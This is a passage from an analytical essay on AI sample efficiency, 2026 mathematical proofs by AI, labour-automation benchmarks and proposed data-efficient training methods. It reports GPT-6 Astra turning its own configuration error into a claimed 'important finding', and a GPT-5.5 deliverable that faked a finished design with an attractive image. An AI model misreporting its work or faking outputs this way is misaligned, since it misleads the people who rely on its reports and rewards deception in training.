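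Some of the results also went against what the literature suggested, so a model that only reproduced expert opinion would have advised against attempting them. OpenAI's October release included a method for multiplying n-digit numbers in fewer than n log n steps. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls the claim "utterly ridiculous" because experts widely believed n log n was the best possible, but he finds it plausible and credits the model with brilliant ideas. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was more surprised by the lower bound for matrix multiplication than by the value 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, says he had never expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

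As far as mathematicians can tell, the Riemann proof needed no new kind of mathematics, but that doesn't make it unoriginal. According to Zador, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. The chain of theta lifts looks like such a connection. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also drew heavily on existing tools, and nobody takes that as evidence that Wiles couldn't generalise.

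The Riemann proof is a poor test of what a model can do alone, because a person, Alpöge, chose the analogy with Stepanov. Navier–Stokes is a better test, though people had done groundwork there too. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) describes how Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge built on Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's research into fluids that break down under an external force while working on related equations.

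New concepts would be stronger evidence of generalisation than more answers to people's questions. In the 1830s, Évariste Galois introduced groups to decide which polynomial equations can be solved using radicals, and mathematicians and physicists now use them widely. If an AI system defined an object that nobody had asked for, and others found it useful in unrelated problems, that would be hard to call a search through known material. The long chains of theta lifts could turn out to be such a tool, but it may take years to find out.

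Two experiments could give an answer sooner. Researchers could train a model on data that excludes papers on theta lifts and see whether it reinvents them, although training a frontier model for one test would be very expensive. A cheaper test would use new axiom systems that have no literature. Mathematicians and models would get the same amount of time to find interesting theorems in each system. If the models' lead depends on what they have read, it should shrink sharply.

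For now, the proofs are strong evidence against the claim that foundation models can't reason well from first principles, at least where people have stated the principles and a machine can check the result. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that these models learn less efficiently than people, because no mathematician has read more than a small fraction of the literature the models trained on, or could write 130 billion tokens of notes on one problem.

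### Solving and understanding

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medallists, including Tao, Manjul Bhargava and Maryna Viazovska, signed a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that mathematicians want understanding, and that a solution is only a proxy for it. Mathematicians pursue famous problems largely because the attempt tends to produce ideas that explain other things. In *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, Voss (2026) summarises their complaint as being that companies put competitive speed ahead of verification, credit and passing understanding between researchers.

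Buckmaster and Alpöge's experience illustrates the complaint. By 22 August, they had a Lean-checked AI proof of a related result about fluids, and they began turning difficult machine-generated arguments into readable papers. OpenAI's agents started on 1 September, after staff heard rumours of a breakthrough, and solved the full Navier–Stokes problem four days later. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair solved the related problem first.

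Harvey shares some of the medallists' distress and notes that most of the people who released the October papers do not understand them. But he thinks blaming the company misses the larger point that a machine now solves hard problems "far better than any human". He also had long discussions with Claude to understand the new multiplication algorithms, so AI can produce results that people don't yet understand and also help them understand those results.

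People have also begun to understand the Riemann proof. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, produced a 164-page guide with help from several AI systems a day after the announcement, and a 265-page version a day later. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms but proves none of them outright (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A shortened Lean proof followed on 25 November. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) then gave a short derivation that assumes one arithmetic estimate.

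Zador thinks a theory feels like an explanation when it is compressed enough to run in one's head, as Newton's law of gravity is. By that standard, a proof of 17 million lines resembles the transformer that predicted orbits accurately without containing a simple law. But Alpöge released the code before looking for a shorter argument, and Lean proofs include steps that a mathematician would skip. Some AI-generated proofs are also short enough for people to follow. The invariant subspace paper is only five pages long, according to the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

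## Whether data-hungry models can still do most paid work

Unlike theorem proving, most paid work has no stated axioms and no program that can check every step. A model trained very inefficiently could still do much of this work, because the developer pays for the training once and can then run many copies.

### What it costs to copy a skill

Suppose it costs $50 million to train a model to process a certain kind of insurance claim. Spread over 10 million claims, the training costs $5 per claim. If running the model and checking its work cost another $10 per claim, and a person would charge $60, the model does the job for a quarter of the price.

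In general, if training costs F and each of N tasks costs c to run and check, the model's average cost per task is F/N + c. The model is cheaper than a person who charges h per task when N is greater than F/(h − c), which in this example is a million claims.

| Claims processed | Training cost per claim | Total cost per claim | Person's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $5 | $15 | $60 |
| 1 million | $50 | $60 | $60 |
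| 100,000 | $500 | $510 | $60 |

Sample efficiency affects only F. If a more efficient learner needed a hundredth of the data and cost a hundredth as much to train, it would break even at 10,000 claims. Inefficient learning therefore raises the number of times a task must come up before training a model for it is worth the cost, but it doesn't prevent automation.

That leaves people with tasks that are rare, local or fast-changing. If a type of claim occurs 20,000 times a year worldwide, a model would take 50 years to process the million claims it needs to pay for itself. For one insurer's peculiar procedure, used 5,000 times a year, it would take 200 years. If new laws make the training obsolete every two years, the model has to process 500,000 claims a year to break even.

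Developers can lower the threshold with training that improves several skills at once, which spreads its cost over all of them. A model that can learn an insurer's procedure from a manual in its prompt also needs no separate training for that insurer. Running costs are falling too, and Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. But the best models remain expensive. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so a task that takes 100,000 output tokens costs $5, not counting the input. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

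If a person has to redo every claim the model gets wrong, and the training is already paid for, the model saves money whenever its success rate is above c/h, which is only 17% in the example. But if checking a claim takes as long as processing it, the model saves nothing even if it is always right.

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel says that how much of a job one can't train for in advance depends more on the job than on AI. He gives bank tellers and travel agents as examples of work so predictable that companies automated it long ago. The teller example is less clear-cut than he suggests. The economist James Bessen found that cash machines reduced the number of tellers per American branch, but banks then opened more branches, and the total number of tellers did not fall for decades.

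*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) scores 19,000 work tasks to predict which jobs are most exposed to AI automation. The scores depend partly on how much data exists on a task and how much the task relies on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. Better-paid occupations also tended to be more exposed. These are predictions from theory, and models look less capable in tests of actual work than these predictions suggest.

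### Freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete through the website Upwork. They include product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and data analysis. The projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours (mean 29) and cost a median of $200 (mean $633). The agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Three trained evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version, and the agent succeeds if at least two think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

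When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. With only 240 projects, chance could move the top score by four or five points either way. Scale Labs' leaderboard ranks Fable 5 first but has no scores for GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 or other models from the autumn, so it may well understate what the best agents can now do.

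Some of the improvement came from a better set-up. Agents in the first round had $30 per project and, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), a limit of one hour. In July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. But Fable 5 did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8 with the same tools, so much of the gain probably came from the models.

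At a 15.8% success rate, an agent would earn an average of about $100 per project attempted, if the projects it completed were typical in price. It would be profitable only if running it and checking its work cost less than that. Checking the work is hard. On one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. An automated judge, tuned to agree with people about older models, passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as human evaluators did. A developer who used such a judge in reinforcement learning would reward faked work like the bathroom picture.

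Agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people more hours. Current models cannot reliably transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they finish in minutes some digital art and coding tasks that would take a person hours. We would expect this if success depends more on how well training covered a task than on how hard people find it, though the tools and file formats involved must also matter.

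The RLI leaves out physical work, direct contact with clients and anything whose results take months to judge. Many of its tasks also involve pictures, sound or video, which models handle less well than text. In February 2026, the best RLI score was about 4%, but GPT-5.2 Pro's work equalled or beat a professional's on 74% of tasks in GDPval, an OpenAI test made up mostly of research and writing tasks from 44 occupations. Brand and Burnham warn that even a perfect score on either test would not mean that AI could do the whole job. Each task comes with a complete brief, so the model never has to ask what the client wants or remember what the company decided last month. They expect that if AI scored that well, people would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time delegating and checking.

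Results also depend heavily on the standard used to judge the work. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that graded AI work from 1 to 9. In late 2025, work on about 65% of tasks scored at least 7, meaning it was usable without edits, but the chance of a 9, for superior work, never exceeded 50%. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work described by The Decoder, Fable 5 scored highest but fully solved only 3% of tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources.

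Newer models do better on some professional work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 long tasks with verifiable outcomes from 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of them, with an average score of 77.4%, which suggests that it nearly completed many of the tasks it failed.

### A research institute tests its own work

Epoch AI, a research institute, has tried to automate its own staff's work. In an early test, AI agents failed all three tasks, each of which staff had actually done. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the institute then ran a larger test, giving six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task, without human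 help.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, each meeting 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. They count this as failure, since a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task. They also doubt that the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but crammed too much into its chart. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

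Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

This evidence comes from one small employer whose staff chose the tasks, and research is less repetitive than most office work. The test also gets harder as the models improve. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If an employer keeps removing the tasks a model can do, the model will always appear to fail at what remains. Still, Astra's misreading of its own experiment is a serious error that someone who had run a few experiments would probably catch.

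### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A worker also has to be reliable at simple things. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, so the researchers could measure whether a model that succeeds once keeps succeeding.

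The best five models answered 96 to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when the researchers required consistent success across repeated attempts and variants. Random errors alone would explain much of that fall, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The chance of an error grows with the length of the job. At 97% accuracy per step, 100 steps in a row would all go right about 5% of the time, compared with about 90% of the time at 99.9% accuracy. Agents can notice and correct some of their errors, so their chances of completing real work are better than this calculation implies.

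The researchers chose questions for which a model's failure would be surprising, so models fail the exam more often than they would fail everyday questions. The exam is more useful for showing where models are weak. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. This is consistent with the poor results on the RLI's visual projects, and it suggests that the errors come more from poor visual perception, which better training on images might improve, than from a general inability to think.

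### Revenue, productivity and employment

Patel takes AI companies' revenue as evidence that training models directly on common tasks is very valuable. The revenue shows that customers find the models useful, but not that the models replace workers or that the training has paid for itself. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025, or about 0.1% of American wages and salaries. Its revenue has grown since, but would have to reach 100 times its 2025 level to equal 10% of those wages and salaries. This comparison understates how much work the models do, because a model that does a $60 task for $15 brings in much less than the wage it replaces.

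In an older study that is still one of the best on productivity, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant trained on earlier support conversations. The agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, with novices gaining most and the most experienced agents gaining little. The assistant had apparently learned to copy what good agents do and helped the others do the same.

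The evidence on employment is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected, which fits the idea that models can replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge learned on the job. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect on earnings or hours in Danish records. Both studies predate the models of 2026, and Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, so the effects may now be larger.

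Even very capable models need not reduce employment in proportion to the work they do. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents could spend more time on a client's aims and strategy. If each lawyer could then handle ten times as many cases, demand would have to grow tenfold for the profession to keep its size. Demand did grow enough in the case of bank branches, at least for a while. Patel's bet on rising demand for software engineers relies on similar reasoning.

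### The case that general intelligence means learning fast

Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the idea that enough training can make up for slow learning. In a late 2025 essay, Bouchard argues that a large set of skills learned inefficiently isn't general intelligence, and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000. The argument rests partly on a definition like Chollet's and partly on the claim that slow learners will fail at ordinary work.

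Part of Bouchard's case is that the training data for some work is scarce or doesn't exist. There are hardly any recordings of psychotherapy sessions, because of privacy, and even professors find it hard to show students how an experienced therapist works. High-stakes negotiations happen in private, and a factory tool may appear in few videos or none. If a model needs a thousand times as much data as a person, nobody can supply it. Developers can pay experts to act out such situations, as they already pay them for other training data, but an acted session may leave out what makes a real one difficult. I think this is Bouchard's strongest argument, and the cost formula supports it, since rare data makes training expensive and rare tasks give the developer little chance to earn that money back.

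Bouchard offers another argument, that a system with fixed skills will soon fall behind because nearly all occupations keep changing, research most of all. Bouchard's example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, which could beat a professional in a best-of-five match. In a best-of-100 match played over a month, Bouchard expects the professional to find its weaknesses and win. Some top players suspected that AlphaStar's results levelled off because the few hundred people at its level met it repeatedly and learned how it played.

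Current models adapt better than AlphaStar did because they can use what is in their context. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model with fixed weights can work out the rules of a new game. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model can keep notes from one context window to the next and search its earlier work. Developers can also train the next model on whatever has changed, which works when the change affects many customers and they can wait a few months. Retraining does little when a manager changes a procedure that must be followed right away, though a written explanation may be enough.

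Mantell and Stewart describe a useful test of adaptation with Slay the Spire, a card-based strategy game, and its 2026 sequel, which models had read far less about. Astra won 35% of its games at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with 17% for the original. This shows that Astra's skill doesn't depend entirely on years of published advice, but not that it plays the new game better, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Astra adapts to a new game but remains well behind people who have practised it. The best human players win about 95% of games in the sequel and 85% in the original.

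Two other parts of Bouchard's case now look weak. Bouchard wrote that language models had not produced one correct and novel idea in any academic field, which the mathematical proofs of 2026 refute. Bouchard also relied on Ord's estimate of the electricity needed to scale up reinforcement learning further, but models improved greatly in 2026 while using far less. A further argument, that models cannot learn from video as they learn from text, has held up better because many of the errors on Humanity's First Exam are visual.

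Even if Bouchard is right that nearly every job requires some quick learning, models might still do most of the work. If every job consisted of nine hours of routine for each hour that needs quick learning, a model that did only the routine would do 90% of the work but could not fully replace anyone. Whether it does most economically valuable work would then depend on whether one counts tasks or whole jobs. OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to work, which favours counting tasks, but it also requires the system to be highly autonomous, and this model would need a person for one hour in ten.

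### Claims that AGI has arrived

People who say AGI has arrived generally use a different standard from OpenAI's. Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current models already have general intelligence because they show much of the breadth and depth of human ability. They pointed out that we don't require individual people to be experts in everything or free of strange errors. A system could meet this standard without being able to hold down a job.

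Among the leading companies, OpenAI has come close to declaring that it has reached AGI, with Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era". Its written announcement of Astra includes the phrase "a new generation of intelligence" and reports scores of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 40.9% on the company's own data science tasks. Without human scores for comparison, we can't tell from these figures whether Astra outperforms people, but they give little support to the claim that it outperforms them at most valuable work.

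Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, defines AGI more narrowly in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He says this excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this standard because its abilities are still uneven. When asked to recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, Fable built a website covering 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors in it. But the first version was joyless and the second was childish, and Fable didn't notice either problem until he pointed it out.

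Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes a month of his time. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment salespeople about the parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties for the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan in a semester. He stopped before launch, partly because he feared that customers would get nothing good for their money. He thinks AGI has probably not arrived if it means consistently running a business without help, but he suspects that a few hours of human work a week would be enough to make a real attempt.

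## Proposed ways to learn from less data

A model that needed less data could learn the rare and fast-changing tasks that now cost too much to train for. Researchers have proposed many methods for building one, and a few of these methods already match people in narrow settings.

### Practising in imagination

A reinforcement-learning agent usually learns only from what happens when it acts. An agent with a world model, a learned model of how its surroundings change, can also predict the results of actions it didn't take and learn from those predictions.

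Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap used this idea to build Dreamer 4, an agent that looks for diamonds in the video game Minecraft (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). To find one, a player has to gather wood, make a series of better tools and dig, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 trained only on 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, without access to the game.

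A network with 2 billion parameters first learned to predict the next video frames from earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete any of 20 tasks, such as making a pickaxe. Finally, it practised on its own predictions. Starting from a moment in a recording, it chose actions, predicted the frames that would follow, and predicted whether it had completed the task. Reinforcement learning made actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, with a penalty for straying far from how people play.

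In 1,000 one-hour test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron one 29% of the time, and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. It still did far better than earlier agents that learned only from recordings. An OpenAI agent trained on 100 times as much video rarely got further than making sticks. Another agent started from Gemma 3, a Google model with broad pretraining on text and images, and imitated the same recordings Dreamer 4 learned from. It made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time.

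Dreamer 4 is not yet as efficient as a person. It learned from recordings equal to a year of play at seven hours a day, and a beginner with a guidebook would surely find a diamond much sooner. The developers also gave it the sequence of tasks that leads to a diamond. An earlier version needed no recordings. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), it found diamonds within 100 million steps of play, or about 1,400 hours, though with simplified commands for making tools.

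In a side experiment that may matter more than the diamond result, Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all 2,541 hours of video but included the players' key presses for only 100 of those hours. It predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as a model trained with key presses for every hour. If this holds outside Minecraft, a model could learn how the world behaves from ordinary web video and would need only a little experience of acting.

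*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a world model to plan each move as well as to learn. Its agent turns the screen into a compact list of numbers, then predicts how each of several actions would change that list and what reward would follow. It drops the less promising actions and looks further ahead along the rest. It then trains itself to favour the action the search rated highest, so the next search starts from better guesses. It also uses its improved model to revise its estimates of how good past situations were.

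The agent trained on 26 Atari games, starting from random weights, with about two hours of play per game. The human scores come from a professional games tester who had also practised for about two hours. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the tester scores 1, the agent averaged 2.43, with a median of 1.29. The average is misleading because three games (Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix) contribute about half of the total. The agent beat the tester in 15 of the 26 games.

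| Game | Random play | Person | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 2 | 31 | 400 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 |
| Qbert | 164 | 13,455 | 16,058 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 |

In nine of the games, the tester beat every learning method the team compared. Knoche observes that the agents win mostly at fast games with frequent rewards and lose where a player must explore for a long time before scoring. In Private Eye, a detective game, a person who already knows what a clue is has a great advantage over a network that has seen only that game. This fits the earlier platform-game experiment, in which people became much slower once familiar objects were unrecognisable. Still, the 15 wins show that a network with no prior knowledge can learn some tasks from as little experience as an adult needs.

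Byrnes objects that imagined practice should count as practice. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing about 40 million games against itself. If a later program played only 100 real games and simulated the rest, he would still count the other 39,999,900. People can't be playing millions of imagined games without noticing, since someone imagining a chess game takes in little else. The objection is fair when EfficientZero V2 is treated as a model of human learning, but it matters less to a company with plenty of computers and very little data.

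### Why language models do not train this way

Reinforcement learning for language models normally uses real attempts rather than practice in a world model. This makes sense for programming and mathematics, because running the code or checking the answer takes less compute and is more accurate than predicting the result.

It doesn't help with negotiating a contract or managing a project for six months, where real attempts are slow and costly. A language model contains a good deal of knowledge about how such work goes, but Knoche argues that developers can't cleanly separate that knowledge from the rest of the model and run it as a simulator. Developers have done this in narrow cases. Google, for example, had its medical system AMIE practise consultations with simulated patients, and the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model partly on conversations with invented users.

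Errors are a major obstacle to using imagined practice more broadly. If each imagined step has a 1% chance of going wrong, only 37% of imagined sequences are still right after 100 steps. Reinforcement learning makes this worse by rewarding the agent for any error that works in its favour. Hafner and colleagues had people try 16 tasks inside several Minecraft world models. People completed 14 in Dreamer 4 but only 5 in a rival model called Oasis. In Oasis, a player who placed a few blocks soon saw large structures appear that nobody had built, so an agent practising there would learn that placing a few blocks produces a building. Even Dreamer 4's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, whereas a simulated negotiation would have to stay consistent for weeks.

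The steps would also need to be larger. A person planning a trip thinks about booking a flight, not about each key press. A commenter under Knoche's essay points out that few world models can switch between levels of detail, although this is easy in language. The Schema harness described earlier avoids some of these problems by having the model write its world model as a program, which works only when a program can capture the rules.

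Results from self-driving cars suggest that a world model may not be enough. Waymo and Tesla both train their systems inside simulators learned from video, yet those systems still use far more driving data than a person does. Knoche blames the small computers in the cars. That may be right, but the best-funded use of world models hasn't yet shown human-like efficiency.

### Patterns before words

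Another idea, which needs fewer resources, is to have a language model practise finding rules before it reads any text. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generate training sequences from a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, each cell changes according to its own state and those of its neighbours. A small network with random weights sets the rule for these changes, and each sequence uses a new rule. The team measures how predictable each sequence is with an ordinary file-compression program and discards those that are too predictable.

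The model receives each grid as a row of tokens and learns to predict the next token. To do this, it has to infer the current rule from the earlier grids and apply it, which resembles learning from examples in a prompt. Knowing facts or word meanings doesn't help. This training used 164 million tokens, enough for about 80,000 different rules. The model then trained on ordinary text in the usual way.

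Training on grids before text reduced perplexity on new text by 4 to 6%, and the models reached the performance of normally trained models 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, even counting the time spent on grids. The grids prepared a model for further text better than 1.6 billion tokens of extra text did. When the team erased the attention weights after the grid training, most of the benefit disappeared. The grid-trained models also had far more of the attention circuits that support in-context learning.

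The method adds almost no overhead and saves both data and computation. But a 1.6-fold saving is tiny beside a 100,000-fold gap, and reasoning improved only modestly. The share of school mathematics problems solved, with 32 tries at each, rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. Lee and colleagues tested models of up to 3 billion parameters. The improvement grew with model size on one collection of text and shrank on another, so the effect on frontier models is hard to predict.

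### Rewriting the corpus

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to use the connections between documents, such as a scientific paper and the code that implements it. They first search the corpus for pairs of documents on similar subjects, then train a model to write the second document in each pair from the first. Finally, they use that model to write new documents based on those in the whole corpus, and train a fresh model on the original and generated documents together.

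Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of real text and 75 billion of synthetic text. Compared with repeating the real text, adding synthetic text raised average accuracy on question-answering tests by 2.3 points, while using 20 times as much real text raised it by 5.5 points. The gain from synthetic text was therefore 42% of the gain from more real text. In a larger experiment with 50 billion real tokens, it was 48%.

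Scores on such tests tend to rise with the logarithm of the amount of data. If that holds here, capturing 42% of the benefit in the first result is equivalent to having about 20^0.42, or 3.5, times as much real text, rather than 42% of the extra data. In the larger experiment, the method achieved only about a sixth of the improvement in plain text prediction that more real data brought, measured on one standard collection.

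The synthetic documents also contain mistakes. For example, a real review of San Diego coffee houses called the staff at Café Lestat average, but a synthetic version called them amazing. Automated checks found factual errors in 15% of the synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 9% in the larger one, compared with 2% of the real ones.

Yang and colleagues think their method works because transformers are poor at connecting facts in their training text. A model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A, a weakness earlier researchers named the reversal curse. A better learner would make such connections on its own and gain much less from the synthetic text.

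### Predicting ideas instead of words

Predicting tokens may itself be wasteful. Yann LeCun has long argued that a network should instead predict its own internal representation of the missing part of its input. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, calculate how much data this could save.

This work uses an artificial language with several hidden layers. To write a sentence, a program starts with one hidden symbol and replaces it with one of *m* short sequences of symbols, picked at random. It then replaces each of those symbols in the same way, and so on for *L* rounds. The learner receives only the final sequence. Real sentences have a somewhat similar structure, since they divide into clauses, clauses into phrases, and phrases into words.

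A learner can recover the hidden layers by noticing which sequences are interchangeable. In English, "the dog" and "a cat" appear in similar surroundings, which suggests that both are the same kind of phrase. But the evidence weakens with distance. Each random choice that the learner doesn't yet understand, between a sequence and the token it has to predict, blurs the connection and multiplies the examples needed by *m*. The higher layers are furthest from the visible tokens, so a learner that predicts tokens needs about

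*v* × *m*^(*L* + 1)

sentences, where *v* is the number of symbols in each layer.

Suppose instead that the learner labels the phrases it has found and then predicts those labels. The second layer is now as close to its targets as the first layer was to the tokens. Every layer is equally easy, and the learner needs only about

*v* × *m*³

sentences, however many layers there are. With ten symbols per layer, ten options for each and six layers, that is 10,000 sentences instead of 100 million.

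Korchinski and colleagues prove this, apart from a logarithmic factor, for a simple algorithm that sorts sequences into groups. They then test data2vec, an existing method that trains two copies of a network. The first copy receives text with some tokens hidden and is trained to predict the internal activations that the second produces from the full text. The second copy's weights slowly follow the first's, so the targets become more abstract as training proceeds. In experiments with four layers, the data needed grew roughly as *m*³. A transformer of the same size trained to predict hidden tokens needed far more data, as the theory predicts.

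The theory could explain a gap of many orders of magnitude, which no measured improvement to pretraining comes close to doing. But the artificial language is much simpler than a real one, because its sentences all have the same shape, no sequence is ambiguous, and no phrase can contain another of its own kind. In 2025, Jihoon Tack and colleagues at Meta trained a language model on real text to predict abstract features as well as tokens, and it matched ordinary training with about a fifth less data. Korchinski and colleagues propose comparing data2vec with next-token prediction on real text, using different amounts of data. If they are right, the two should differ most when data is scarce.

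### Huge networks, little text

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the pseudonymous AI writer Gwern suggests that today's networks are too small to learn the way people do. Gwern proposes training a model with trillions of parameters on a small, varied and carefully filtered set of texts, using large training steps whose size rises and falls. These steps should repeatedly push the network out of solutions that merely memorise the text, until it reaches one that generalises well.

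The idea draws on an effect called grokking. Small networks trained on arithmetic sometimes memorise the examples, get new ones wrong for a long time, and then suddenly get nearly all of them right. Gwern predicts that the proposed giant network would also look poor until late in training, remember few details, and be hard to fool with deliberately altered inputs. He sees a similar pattern in people, who develop slowly and forget most of what they read. He rates the proposal "unlikely" to be right but scores its importance ten out of ten.

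Smaller experiments support part of it. Kim and colleagues found that larger networks kept improving on a fixed body of text when trained with strong weight decay. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that randomly hiding parts of the text helps further. It also finds that the Chinchilla formula fits poorly when data is scarce and computing power is plentiful, and that a formula in which model size and data interact fits better. This weakens Patel's calculation that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed only about tenfold.

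*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that very strong weight decay makes models worse when data is abundant, which may explain why developers don't use it. With 100 million tokens of text, ten times the usual weight decay became the best choice at a fairly small computing budget, but with 400 million tokens, it became the best choice only with about 13 times as much computation.

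None of this tests Gwern's main claim. Kim and colleagues saw the loss fall smoothly as networks grew, but their largest single network had only about seven parameters per token of text, while the brain has roughly 500,000 synapses for each word a person encounters by age 18.

A serious test could train a network of 10 trillion parameters on 200 million tokens for 50 passes, which would take about as much computation as Chinchilla did in 2022. Memory is the harder part, because training would need about 160 terabytes, the capacity of some 2,000 processors with 80 gigabytes each. A leading company could easily afford that, but Gwern suggests trying arithmetic and small images first.

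### Searching for the shortest rule

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which solves ARC-AGI puzzles without neural networks. AlexNot searches for short programs that turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It selects the one that describes the examples most compactly, counting both the program's length and any errors left to correct.

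A preference for simple rules lets a learner manage with two or three examples. If the answer is the mirror image of a grid of 100 cells in ten colours, listing its colours takes 332 bits, but an instruction to reflect the grid might take only 20. A rule that short is unlikely to fit several examples by accident, so it will probably work on the next one.

Finding the rule is the hard part because the number of possible programs grows so quickly with length. With 50 basic operations, there are about 6 million four-step programs but 39 trillion eight-step ones. AlexNot keeps a population of programs, alters the better ones, and uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search. The detectors cover concepts such as movement and counting, which developmental psychologists think infants understand very early.

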